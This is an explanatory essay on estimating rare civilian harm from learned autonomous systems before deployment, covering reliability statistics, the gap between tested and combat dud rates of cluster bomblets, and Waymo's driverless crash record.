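# Estimating rare civilian harm from learned autonomous systems before deployment

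## What is being estimated and how many trials it takes

Autonomous machines such as driverless taxis and armed drones can injure or kill bystanders. Estimating that harm before deployment means putting a number on it, or at least an upper limit, using only evidence available before the machine goes into general use: live trials, simulations, the record of similar machines, and knowledge of the design. Reliability engineers have worked on the same problem for decades, mostly in aircraft controls and nuclear protection systems. The problem is harder for learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules.

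A harm can be too rare to show up in a trial and still occur many times in deployment. Suppose a system harms a bystander once in 100,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has a 99% chance of passing without incident, but an operator who then uses the system a million times should expect about ten incidents. Even if the trial was run well, it was too small. Once the tester has decided what to count, simple arithmetic gives the number of uses needed.

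### A rate of what, per what

The failure rate to be estimated is the probability of a civilian-harm event per demand. A civilian-harm event is one occurrence in which the system kills or injures a person who is not a legitimate target or, in civil use, a bystander. A demand is one opportunity for the harm to occur, such as an engagement, a mile, a flight hour or a test scenario. Both terms can be defined in different ways, and the choice of definitions can change the failure rate by a factor of thousands.

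One example, with invented numbers, is a type of armed drone that patrols a town and picks its targets with a trained image classifier. In a year, drones of this type make 10,000 two-hour flights, classify 100 people per flight, and release a weapon on one flight in ten. Four strikes hurt civilians, and one of those four kills somebody.

| Demand | Demands in the year | Any civilian killed or injured (4 events) | A civilian killed (1 event) |
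|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flight | 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flight hour | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Person classified | 1,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The same year of flying can correctly be reported as "1 in 250" or "one in a million", depending on what is counted. Changing the demand doesn't affect how much flying a test needs, because the number of demands grows as fast as the rate shrinks. Changing the event does affect it, and measuring deaths alone takes four times as much flying as measuring deaths and injuries together. The choice can also hide harm. A rate per engagement leaves out a drone that loses power and falls into a street on a flight with no engagement, and a count of strikes leaves out how many people each strike hurt.

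Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, converted a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions into a rate per input for a program that reads its inputs ten times a second, and got 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Some systems suit one denominator better than another. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest measuring their failure rate per flight rather than per hour. Thresholds from different fields rarely share a denominator, so they have to be converted before they can be ranked. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, quote 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects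 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for crashes of autonomous vehicles.

A failure rate also depends on where the system is used, because it is an average over the operating distribution, which is the mix of situations the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. He and colleagues write this average as the expected value E[f(x)], where x is a scenario drawn from the distribution and f(x) is 1 if the scenario turns out unsafe and 0 if it turns out safe. Suppose the drone harms a civilian in 1 of 10,000 engagements on empty streets and in 1 of 100 near a crowd. If 5% of engagements are near a crowd, the failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. If the fighting moves towards the market and that share rises to 20%, the rate becomes about 1 in 480, even though the drone's software is unchanged.

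Unlike the weather, people respond to the drone, and an enemy who works out what the classifier looks for will dress, move or hide accordingly. Such behaviour has no fixed frequency because it depends on the system itself. He and colleagues call these variables adversarial and propose evaluating the system at their reasonable worst case. The result is an upper limit on the rate of harm against a capable opponent, which may be well above the rate later observed.

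### How many trials without a failure

A zero-failure test counts as passed only if no failure occurs in a fixed number of demands. If the failure rate is p, a single demand goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses n so large that a system exactly at the limit p would get through only 5% of the time:

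(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives an upper confidence bound when a test produces no failures. After n demands without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the stated confidence (95% from here on, unless stated otherwise) is about 3/n.

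| Failure rate to rule out | Demands needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failure in the test would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain for autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Calculating that probability requires more than the test result, as the Bayesian argument below explains.

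Systems that are safer than required can also fail zero-failure tests. A system with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate about 1/58 of the permitted rate.

If one event occurs, the tester can still compute a bound, but the numerator rises from 3.0 to 4.74. This is the value of m that solves e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, where the left side is the chance of seeing at most one event when the expected number is m. One event in 2,995 demands therefore gives a bound of about 1.6 in 1,000, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 demands in total with no second event. Strictly, the tester has to choose in advance between 2,995 demands with no events and 4,740 with at most one. A tester who plans 2,995 demands, sees one event and then extends the test to 4,740 raises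 the chance of passing a system at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Estimating the rate, and what it means at scale

An upper bound is a modest thing to ask for. Often people want the rate itself, for instance to compare two versions of a system, and then they usually turn to simulation. The plain method, Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw n scenarios from the operating distribution, simulate one run of the system in each from start to finish (a rollout), and report the fraction that end in harm. That fraction has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Its standard deviation divided by p is the relative error:

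relative error = √((1 − p)/(pn)).

López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give the square of the same expression for rare breakdowns of wireless networks, and also conclude that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p. For a relative error of 10%, n must be about 100/p, enough to produce a hundred failures on average. That means a million rollouts for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 100 million for a rate of 1 in a million. At one second each, 100 million rollouts would take a single computer more than three years. With only 3/p rollouts the relative error is 58%, so a sample large enough to set a limit on the failure rate is still too small to estimate it well. Importance sampling is meant to reduce the number of rollouts needed. It draws dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this.

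Expected harm is the failure rate per engagement, p, multiplied by the number of engagements, N. If p is 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 engagements give one expected civilian-harm event. The probability of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or 63%. No civilians are harmed in the other 37% of such campaigns, so even a full campaign without harm is fairly weak evidence that the system is safe.

Because the failure rate is multiplied by the number of engagements, the size of the test must grow in proportion to the planned use. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 engagements without a failure, three times the 100,000 in the campaign itself. A smaller test of 3,000 engagements without a failure only bounds the rate at 1 in 1,000, which is compatible with a hundred events over the campaign.

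Very low targets look less absurd when failures are counted across a whole fleet over many years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at the civil aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that figure covers only one of the many systems on board.

### Four assumptions

None of this arithmetic holds unless four things are true:

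1. Demands are independent: a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely.
2. The system stays the same throughout the test and afterwards in use.
3. The tester draws the test conditions from the operating distribution.
4. Somebody, or some program, detects every harm that occurs.

Testers need more demands when failures cluster. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models clustering by adding one parameter to p, the probability of failure per demand. The new parameter, λ, is the probability that a demand fails if the previous one failed. Demands are independent when λ equals p. When λ is larger, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), separated by longer stretches without failures. The paper's formula for the probability of a test without failures implies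 that a tester needs about 3/(p(1 − λ)) demands. If runs average ten failures, that is ten times the usual 3/p. When λ = 1, the result of the first demand determines all the others, so a system with p = 1/10,000 passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

Failures can occur in runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper by the same two researchers, mentions an autonomous vehicle that makes one mistake after another when driving conditions suddenly change. Fog over the drone's town could similarly cause mistakes in every engagement of an afternoon. Simulated trials can also be correlated, so a thousand rollouts on the same twenty street maps may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

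The second assumption conflicts with how people develop learned systems. The constant-rate calculation of Zhao and colleagues assumes a finalised vehicle in unchanging surroundings, but they acknowledge that manufacturers update their vehicles as road testing goes on. If an engineer retrains the drone's classifier after 2,000 clean engagements, the result is, strictly speaking, a new system that has completed no engagements. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary bug fixes. A bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it.

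The same two authors observe that the reliability of a given operating system differs greatly from site to site, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Likewise, a drone's error-free record on a test range is evidence about its failure rate there, which may differ from its rate elsewhere. In the invented example above, a test confined to empty streets would measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 1,700, and a longer test would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely.

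If observers catch only half of the harmful events, a test with no observed harm gives an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. In automated testing, a program called the test oracle decides whether each run ended in failure. Salako and Zhao list a faulty oracle and unrepresentatively easy tests among the bad reasons a test may show no failures.

A test report cannot establish any of these four conditions by itself. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for constructing safety arguments, therefore separates the claim that the system passed N tests from the claim that the statistical model applies to those tests. Engineers tend to treat the two as one, but the second needs its own evidence.

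### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, argued in separate 1993 papers that no realistic budget would cover the trials needed for the most demanding targets.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, began with the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A single unit would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure, and 10,000 units tested in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one. A test that ends at the first failure is also weak. They calculate that the tester has to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units, to keep the risk of rejecting a good system at 5% and the risk of accepting one ten times worse at one or two percent.

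They then considered the usual shortcuts, one of which is to remove bugs one by one and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, removing six bugs had reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. On the fitted trend, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system, where total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals large faults early, and leaves many small ones that each rarely cause a failure but can still matter together.

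The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the three versions vote. If each version independently fails once in a million executions, two of them will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. In theory, this puts the target within reach. But nobody can verify the independence without observing the joint failures, which brings back the original problem. In less reliable programs, where researchers could observe joint failures, the assumption of independence was wrong. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Several networks trained on the same images would presumably also fail on many of the same inputs.

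Testing is still useful for learned systems. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour in software that runs continuously. According to Salako and Zhao, showing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand at 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 demands, and people do run tests of that size. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that later writers credited them with a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that they never set. They say that what a test can show depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

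Butler and Finelli also found an exception to their rule that fits weapons fairly well. Testing takes less time when demands are rare in use but quick to test. For the same target, a system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to test each one would take 16 days to test. They regarded this as optimistic, since slow systems usually need longer computations and somebody has to judge every answer. Still, a drone makes few engagements in a week and a computer can simulate thousands, so three million simulated engagements may be feasible. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the problem of test length, and that confidence now depended more on whether the test harness and the oracle could be trusted. For simulated engagements, confidence also depends on whether the simulation resembles the real town and its civilians.

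### Why prior belief does not close the gap

A Bayesian assessor treats the unknown failure rate as a random variable. The assessor starts with a prior distribution justified by the system's design and history, then updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the system meets its limit, which the 95% above does not. The assessor might also hope to need fewer trials.

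Without real prior knowledge it does not. An assessor who considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely needs 298 clean demands to reach 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 100, against 299 in the classical calculation. Littlewood and Strigini work out the version in continuous time. Failures arrive at an unknown constant rate, the prior over that rate is flat, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it survives another t hours is then

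t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

They then gave the assessor a genuine prior and asked how strong it would have to be. The requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours of testing without a failure. The conventional choice for this calculation is a prior from the gamma family. If such a prior just meets the requirement after the test, it already gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test was run, and the test raised that chance to 50%. Other priors that meet the requirement start even closer to 50%. The conclusion therefore comes almost entirely from the prior, and the assessor needs good reasons for that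 prior that do not come from the test.

Zhao and colleagues add that with few or no failures, the result is very sensitive to the exact shape of the prior, including details the assessor chose for mathematical convenience and never meant to assert. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this by using the most pessimistic prior compatible with what the assessor can justify, but it cannot make up for missing knowledge.

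With simple hardware, a few measurements can support conclusions about untested conditions. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat bends further as it warms, so measurements at a few temperatures also cover those in between, and the designer can build the strip to withstand more heat than it will ever meet. Littlewood and Strigini list what makes such reasoning work: continuous behaviour, an identifiable stress to leave a margin against, a simple design, and small steps from one proven model to the next. Conventional software normally lacks the continuity and the identifiable stress, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. A good track record also helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded nine times out of nine, and the assessor initially knew nothing about its success rate, the probability of success on the tenth product is 10/11, about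 91%.

A neural network leaves even fewer ways to establish safety than conventional code, which programmers can at least read, prove to have certain properties and repair when they find a fault. The developers of a network choose the data and the objective, and an optimisation procedure produces the function. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) argues that since nobody can predict the result analytically, any measure of how the model relates to reality has to be statistical. Engineers do retrain networks on the cases that went wrong, and sometimes it helps, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) goes too far in claiming that they cannot fix a bug in a network because they do not know where in it the error arose. But they have to test again to know that retraining helped and did no damage elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues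 similarly conclude that machine learning rules out most established methods of assurance for autonomous vehicles, which increases the reliance on operational testing, even though such testing cannot demonstrate the lowest rates by itself.

They do see a way to recover some prior confidence. Many vehicle makers add a simple safety subsystem that does little except stop the car, and engineers can verify it by conventional means if it contains no learned parts. A drone can carry a similar safeguard, such as a hard-coded rule against releasing a weapon outside a given area. Such a rule limits where the drone can do harm, but it does not help determine whether the person in view is a legitimate target, which is the judgement the designers wanted a trained classifier to make.

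## Submunition dud rates: a tested limit checked in the field

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets. Some are duds, meaning they fail to explode. Governments have set limits on how many may fail, armies have fired thousands of bomblets on test ranges to check those limits, and clearance teams counted the duds on the ground in Lebanon after the 2006 war. The case is a useful control because the bomblets have mechanical fuzes and no learned components, so if test and field results differ, machine learning is not the reason.

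Here, each bomblet counts as one demand, and each dud counts as a failure. A dud can cause civilian harm years later, but it is not itself a civilian-harm event.

### How a dud hurts people, and where the 1% came from

The Israeli M85 bomblet was meant to improve on older American types that often failed. An artillery shell carrying 49 of them opens a few hundred metres up. Each bomblet comes out spinning, and the spin and a trailing ribbon release a slide that moves a detonator into line under a striker. This arms the fuze, and hitting the ground should then drive the striker into the detonator. If it doesn't, a slow-burning element should fire the same detonator about 15 seconds after arming. This self-destruct device only works on an armed bomblet, so if the arming sequence stops halfway, the bomblet is left on the ground with 44 grams of explosive inside.

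A jolt can restart the sequence in a dud. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study published by Norwegian People's Aid, describes a trial in which Norwegian researchers put 133 unarmed duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling. They expected none to explode, but 32 did. In April 2007 an M85 dud killed a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata when she disturbed it while gardening. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, 87% of them civilians. Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 117 of those casualties to remnants and 946 to attacks. A limit on duds would not prevent the casualties from attacks.

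Armies had their own reasons to want fewer duds. American submunitions killed at least 25 American service members in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 2004 Norway announced a maximum dud rate of 1% in any weather or terrain. In June 2008 the US Defense Department adopted a policy that, from 2019 onward, it would not use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action suspected that producers and users had chosen the lowest rate they thought they could reach in tests, without asking how it related to civilian casualties.

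The American limit never took effect. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that a Pentagon memo postponed it indefinitely in November 2017. In extreme situations, commanders may use munitions that don't meet the 1% standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017). The new policy also accepts weapons with dud rates above 1% if they disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes, as The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster* explains. The Pentagon has since resumed buying cluster munitions. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* describes a September 2025 contract, worth up to $829.1 million, for a new 155 mm cluster shell, and an Army search that December for American factories able to make 30,000 a year.

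Each American M26 rocket carries 644 M77 bomblets, and a full launcher fires twelve rockets, or 7,728 bomblets. Even a 1% dud rate would leave about 77 duds per salvo.

| Dud rate | Duds from one salvo of twelve rockets |
|---|---|
| 1% (the 2008 limit) | about 77 |
| 5% (the US Army's goal for the M77) | about 390 |
| 16% (a Pentagon figure for the M77) | about 1,240 |
| 23% (the worst M77 test result GAO reports for rockets available in the Gulf War) | about 1,780 |

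### The M85 on the range and in Lebanon

The British test figures below come from a Ministry of Defence letter quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. The other figures come from King and colleagues.

| Setting | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 60 | 2,940 | 22 | 0.7% |
| British stock, fired in Norway, 2005 | 175 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
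| Norwegian stock, fired in Norway, 2006 | 192 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, east of Aytarun | at most 4 | 196 | at least 19 | 10% |
| Lebanon, south-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 12% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12% |

Duds are straightforward to count on the Norwegian range at Hjerkinn. The gunners know how many bomblets they have fired, acoustic and optical sensors record each detonation, and disposal teams search a field of sand and gravel for the bomblets that didn't explode.

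The Israeli army had not released its firing data for Lebanon, so King and colleagues reconstructed the number of shells from debris. A shell leaves an empty casing, usually a crater where the casing lands, a metal plate and a base unit. A clearance team searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 cm, and recorded the position of each dud. Three of the six sites studied in detail gave firm numbers. Where the debris was ambiguous, the researchers assumed more shells, which lowers the dud rate. They counted four shells at the first site in the table, for example, but it probably received three, which would make its rate 13%. They also left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. At Bafliyah this excluded three shells that left 43 duds, and including them would raise the site's rate to 25%.

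If bomblets fail independently, the upper confidence bound for the 2006 Norwegian test is about 1.3%, so the test was large enough to measure the dud rate at Hjerkinn quite well. The British acceptance test found 22 duds in 2,940 bomblets, a rate of 0.75%, but the upper bound is about 1.1%, so even that test did not establish a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The shells in Norway left about half a dud each on average, while the eight shells in Lebanon left more than five each.

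Eight shells is a small sample, and bomblets from the same shell share its spin and opening height, so their failures are probably correlated. The choice of sites is a bigger worry. The UN-run coordination centre listed places where somebody had reported duds, so its list would omit any strike that left none, as King and colleagues acknowledge. Still, selection would have to be extreme to produce these numbers. If bomblets failed independently at the Norwegian rate, only about one shell in 60,000 would leave six or more duds.

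The Mines Advisory Group, a clearance charity, estimated a lower dud rate of 1.5–3% at another M85 site after a brief job there, though it recommended a full search and expected to find more duds. The three sites are good evidence that dud rates near 10% occurred in combat, but weaker evidence that 10% was the average. King and colleagues say they did not set out to find an average, yet their summary puts the likely rate for the M85 in Lebanon at around 10%.

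### The M77

The evidence on the M77 is rougher. The US Army bought the rockets that carried it in lots of about 3,000 and test-fired a sample from each lot before accepting it. Among the lots available for the Gulf War, GAO found dud rates from 2% to 23%. Testers had cooled the rockets from the 23% lots to −25°F before firing, which may explain the high rate. But over half of the 133 lots in stock in August 1990 exceeded 5%, which was a goal, not a requirement. According to the project manager, the Army could not reject rockets for high dud rates because the government supplied the bomblets to the contractor.

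The Army kept no data on dud rates in the Gulf War, but a crude check is possible for Lebanon. Clearance teams had destroyed 57,271 M77 duds there by January 2008. Human Rights Watch cites Israeli soldiers' reports of 1,800 rockets fired, which would have carried 1,159,200 bomblets. The destroyed duds were 4.9% of that total, and if the soldiers' figure is right, the true dud rate must be higher, because the teams had not finished. Human Rights Watch also reports that clearance experts put the average failure rate for many of Israel's submunitions at 25%, but that figure covers several types.

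The minimum dud rate of 4.9% falls within the range of the acceptance test results, so the M77 data cannot be used to estimate how much more often bomblets fail in combat than in tests. Dud rates from acceptance tests of a single design can, however, differ by a factor of ten.

### Where the gap comes from

Hard ground helps an impact fuze work. At Hjerkinn the fuze worked so reliably that only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the self-destruct device, which fired 26 of them and failed on nine. Although the device was the main reason for trusting the M85, the test tried it only 35 times. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that had opened normally were armed, meaning that both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. King and colleagues put the rate of armed duds there at around 5%, about fifty times the 0.1% in the Norwegian test, whereas the rate of unarmed duds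 differed only about fivefold.

Soft soil cannot be the whole explanation, because the ground at the three Lebanese sites was mostly stony and hard. Trees may have contributed. The olive trees of southern Lebanon caught many bomblets, whereas Norwegian testers who once planted spruces on their range recorded none caught in them.

The dud rate also depends on the propellant charge. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more strain on the bomblets as they separate. In the 2006 test the dud rate was 0.92% with four charge modules and 1.47% with five. Norwegian guns could not fire six modules, but some Israeli guns could. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charges it used, but a sixth module would have to raise the dud rate far more than the fifth did to bring it near 10%.

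Testers can also control opening height better than gun crews can in combat. If the shell opens below about 200 metres, M85 bomblets hit the ground faster and at a slant, and on a steep hillside a small map error can make it open that low. King and colleagues do not think the angle at which the shell falls affects the M85. The M77, however, has to strike at roughly 65 to 90 degrees to explode. Of the duds they analysed, US test staff blamed the impact angle for about a fifth, and about half had arming screws that had not come fully loose.

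Age may explain some of the difference between test and field rates, since acceptance tests use new stock. The British rate rose from 0.7% in acceptance tests to 2.3% when the army tested shells already in service. But the Norwegian stock gave about 2% in one test and 1.1% in the larger test of 2006, so results can vary by that much without several years of ageing. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, but King and colleagues doubt that this made much difference to well-kept ammunition.

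A reported dud rate depends on which duds are counted. Israel Military Industries, the maker of the M85, claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which leaves out unarmed duds. The Norwegian result falls from 1.1% to 0.1% under the same rule. The US military adopted a similar measure for the successor to the M26 rocket. A Department of Defense programme report records that in November 2003 the limit became a hazardous dud rate below 2% at most ranges and below 4% at the shortest and longest. The cement-mixer evidence is a good argument against leaving out unarmed duds. The counting rule does not explain the gap between Norway and Lebanon, because the 1.1% and the 10% both include every dud.

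These causes have no agreed shares. Nobody has fired the same stock under both sets of conditions, changing one thing at a time.

### What manufacturers and governments replied

Some defenders of the M85 argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate for Lebanon without Israel's records of where it had fired and how much. That is a fair objection to any national average, but a weaker one at a site where searchers found the remains of three shells and 17 duds. Switzerland and others replied that they had modified their versions of the bomblet. King and colleagues answer that small design changes would not affect most of the causes of failure they found.

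In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, Israel Military Industries defended the M85 by comparing its 0.06% dud rate with rates of 20–40% for American bomblets. The M85 figure counted only armed duds, while the American figures counted all duds.

*Out of Balance* (2011), a report by the campaign group Article 36, says that British officials dismissed outside field data as unsubstantiated or unproven, and that the government had no comparable data of its own and had made little effort to collect any. Norwegian People's Aid is not neutral either, since it opposes cluster munitions. But its M85 study gives the counts behind its percentages, and a co-author was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment.

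The same dispute returned when the United States considered sending cluster shells to Ukraine. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* reported the Pentagon's statement that any shells it sent would have dud rates below that figure. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid said a rate of at least 20% was more realistic for the M42 and M46 bomblets. It based this estimate on its clearance experience, not on a shell-by-shell count like the one in the M85 study.

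### What more trials would have bought

If the Norwegians had fired ten times as many bomblets at Hjerkinn, with the same share of duds, the upper bound would have dropped from about 1.3% to about 1.2%. The extra trials would only have narrowed the interval around the rate for gravel, moderate charges and careful crews, and the rate at the three Lebanese sites would still have been around 10%.

Commanders act on such figures. When British forces fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, they assumed a dud rate of 0.74%, which implies about 760 duds. A Norwegian disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total. As King and colleagues say, this is anecdotal evidence, and nobody kept systematic records that could have confirmed it.

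A tenfold gap for one bomblet in one war can't be used to correct test results for other weapons, and some tests may come much closer to conditions in use. More varied tests would have helped here, but they are expensive and dangerous because somebody has to dig live duds out of mud or undergrowth to count them. Realistic conditions can also spoil the measurement. In 2006 the Norwegian testers stopped for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because its noise interfered with the microphones that counted the explosions.

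## Driverless taxis: what hundreds of millions of miles can show

The Norwegian gravel field used for the bomblet tests did not resemble southern Lebanon. Driverless taxis avoid this problem because most of the evidence about them comes from the streets where they work. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel. Ten years earlier, two researchers at the think tank RAND had calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's record is strong evidence of fewer injuries, but it leaves the question of deaths largely open.

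### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American road death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

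Measuring the rate or proving an improvement takes far more driving. The figures below are for 95% confidence, and the last row assumes a 20% chance of missing a real improvement.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
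| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Proving that a fleet is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, compared with 11 billion for a 20% improvement. Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove, but the RAND formula becomes unreliable for them. It treats the number of deaths as normally distributed, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects is inaccurate for low crash numbers. This hardly matters for a 20% improvement, because testers would see about 99 deaths. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock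 themselves recommend the normal approximation only when testers expect more than 30 events.

### Three serious crashes against 58

Waymo publishes its results on an online data hub. The edition that runs to June 2026 was still the latest in late October, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That edition reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. The headline doesn't give the number of crashes that occurred, but a 94.82% reduction amounting to 55 crashes implies 3 crashes against about 58 expected. In the edition that runs to March, after 220.6 million miles, there were 3 against about 50 expected.

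For a count of 3, the exact 95% Poisson interval is 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes, and if it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Divided by 58, these limits imply a reduction of between 85% and 99%. For the March edition, the reduction is between 83% and 99%. Three crashes are therefore enough to show a large improvement on the benchmark, but not to determine whether Waymo's rate is a seventh of the human rate or a hundredth.

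The evidence is weaker for individual cities. The expected numbers below are based on Waymo's rounded rates and percentages, and the last column does not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Upper confidence bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 19% |
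| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 13% |

The hub lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same zero count. Waymo (2026) mentioned Atlanta's zero count in a June post, but claimed statistical significance there only for the more common crashes that caused any injury or opened an airbag.

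Pedestrians are the closest match to the bystanders in a weapons case. The hub counts pedestrian crashes with any reported injury, and Waymo had 7, compared with 93 expected, a reduction of 93%. The exact interval for the count is 2.8 to 14.4, so the reduction lies between 84% and 97%. Waymo's rate is one such crash per 39 million miles, with an upper confidence bound of one per 21 million. Waymo also had 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected, and 8 involving motorcyclists, compared with 43 expected.

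These figures exclude collisions that injure nobody. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and police reported no injuries, according to Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026). Waymo said the child had stepped out from behind a tall SUV and the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. It also said, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

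### Why deaths are still out of reach

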